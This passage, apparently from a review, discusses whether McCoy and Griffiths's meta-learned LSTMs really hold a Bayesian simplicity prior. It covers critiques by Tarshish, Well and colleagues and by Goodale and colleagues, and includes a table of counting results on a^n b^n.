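If |G| is hard to put into the objective, perhaps a network can get its preference for simple languages before it starts learning. McCoy and Griffiths (2023; final version 2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, with a prior modelled on that of Yang and Piantadosi. Their program draws a language at random from the prior, which favours languages with short descriptions. It trains a copy of an LSTM on some strings from that language, tests the copy on others, and then adjusts the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn the language better. After thousands of rounds, the original has starting weights from which it can learn many such languages quickly.

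McCoy and Griffiths tested these networks on the same 56 formal languages, none of which the networks had seen in their preparation. The networks scored nearly as well as Yang and Piantadosi's learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The prepared networks took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. Their speed made it practical to train them on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, where they handled recursion better than a standard network did.

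Calling the starting weights a prior has some theoretical support. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a correspondence between meta-learning and two-level Bayesian inference, in which earlier tasks supply the prior for the next one.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, reject the claim that McCoy and Griffiths distilled a Bayesian prior into their networks. They argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that stays in the objective throughout learning, whereas starting weights are a single hypothesis. McCoy and Griffiths's networks learn each new language by minimising cross-entropy alone.

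A learner that counts |G| and starts with the toy grammar will keep that grammar. If the learner counts only the data, it will switch to the list of four sentences given a long enough search, so the good start helps only while the search is short or gets stuck.

A short search could be seen as a kind of prior, since it favours hypotheses close to the starting point. A 2018 paper by Erin Grant and colleagues, which McCoy and Griffiths cite, makes this precise. Well and colleagues answer that its proof covers linear regression under particular assumptions, which do not hold for these networks. Even if the proof did apply, closeness in weight space need not match simplicity under the original prior. The network also trains for a fixed number of passes through the data, between 6 and 15 depending on the sample, so training cannot weigh fit against distance from the starting point.

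Well and colleagues then let the training continue for about 55 passes. The loss on the training strings kept falling, but the loss on a million test strings gradually rose, most clearly in languages with a great variety of strings. The rise was small in languages with few common strings, which they explain by the test strings repeating those in training. In one such language, a and aa made up nearly 96% of the test strings, and both had appeared in training.

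They also checked how far the network could count in a^n b^n after McCoy and Griffiths's usual amount of training:

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 commonest strings | Ends strings correctly up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | n = 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | n = 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | n = 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | n = 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | n = 45 |

With 1,000 training strings, the network gets a perfect score on the original measure but predicts the end of the string too early whenever n is above 38. The program that Yang and Piantadosi's learner found for this language is correct for every n. The measure does not detect this difference because the 25 most common strings are short, and many of them occur in training.

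The table also shows that the prepared network could count to 51 after seeing ten strings with at most four a's each, so it must have started with something close to a working counter. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that the preparation gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. In their account, random starting weights lack these mechanisms and training has trouble finding them.

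The two explanations imply different choices of training languages. The language ab, abab, ababab and so on is arguably simpler than a^n b^n, so it would be sampled more often under a simplicity prior, but a network can learn it without counting. Goodale and colleagues therefore predict that training on languages like a^n b^n, which require more elaborate mechanisms, will produce better learners than training on simpler ones.
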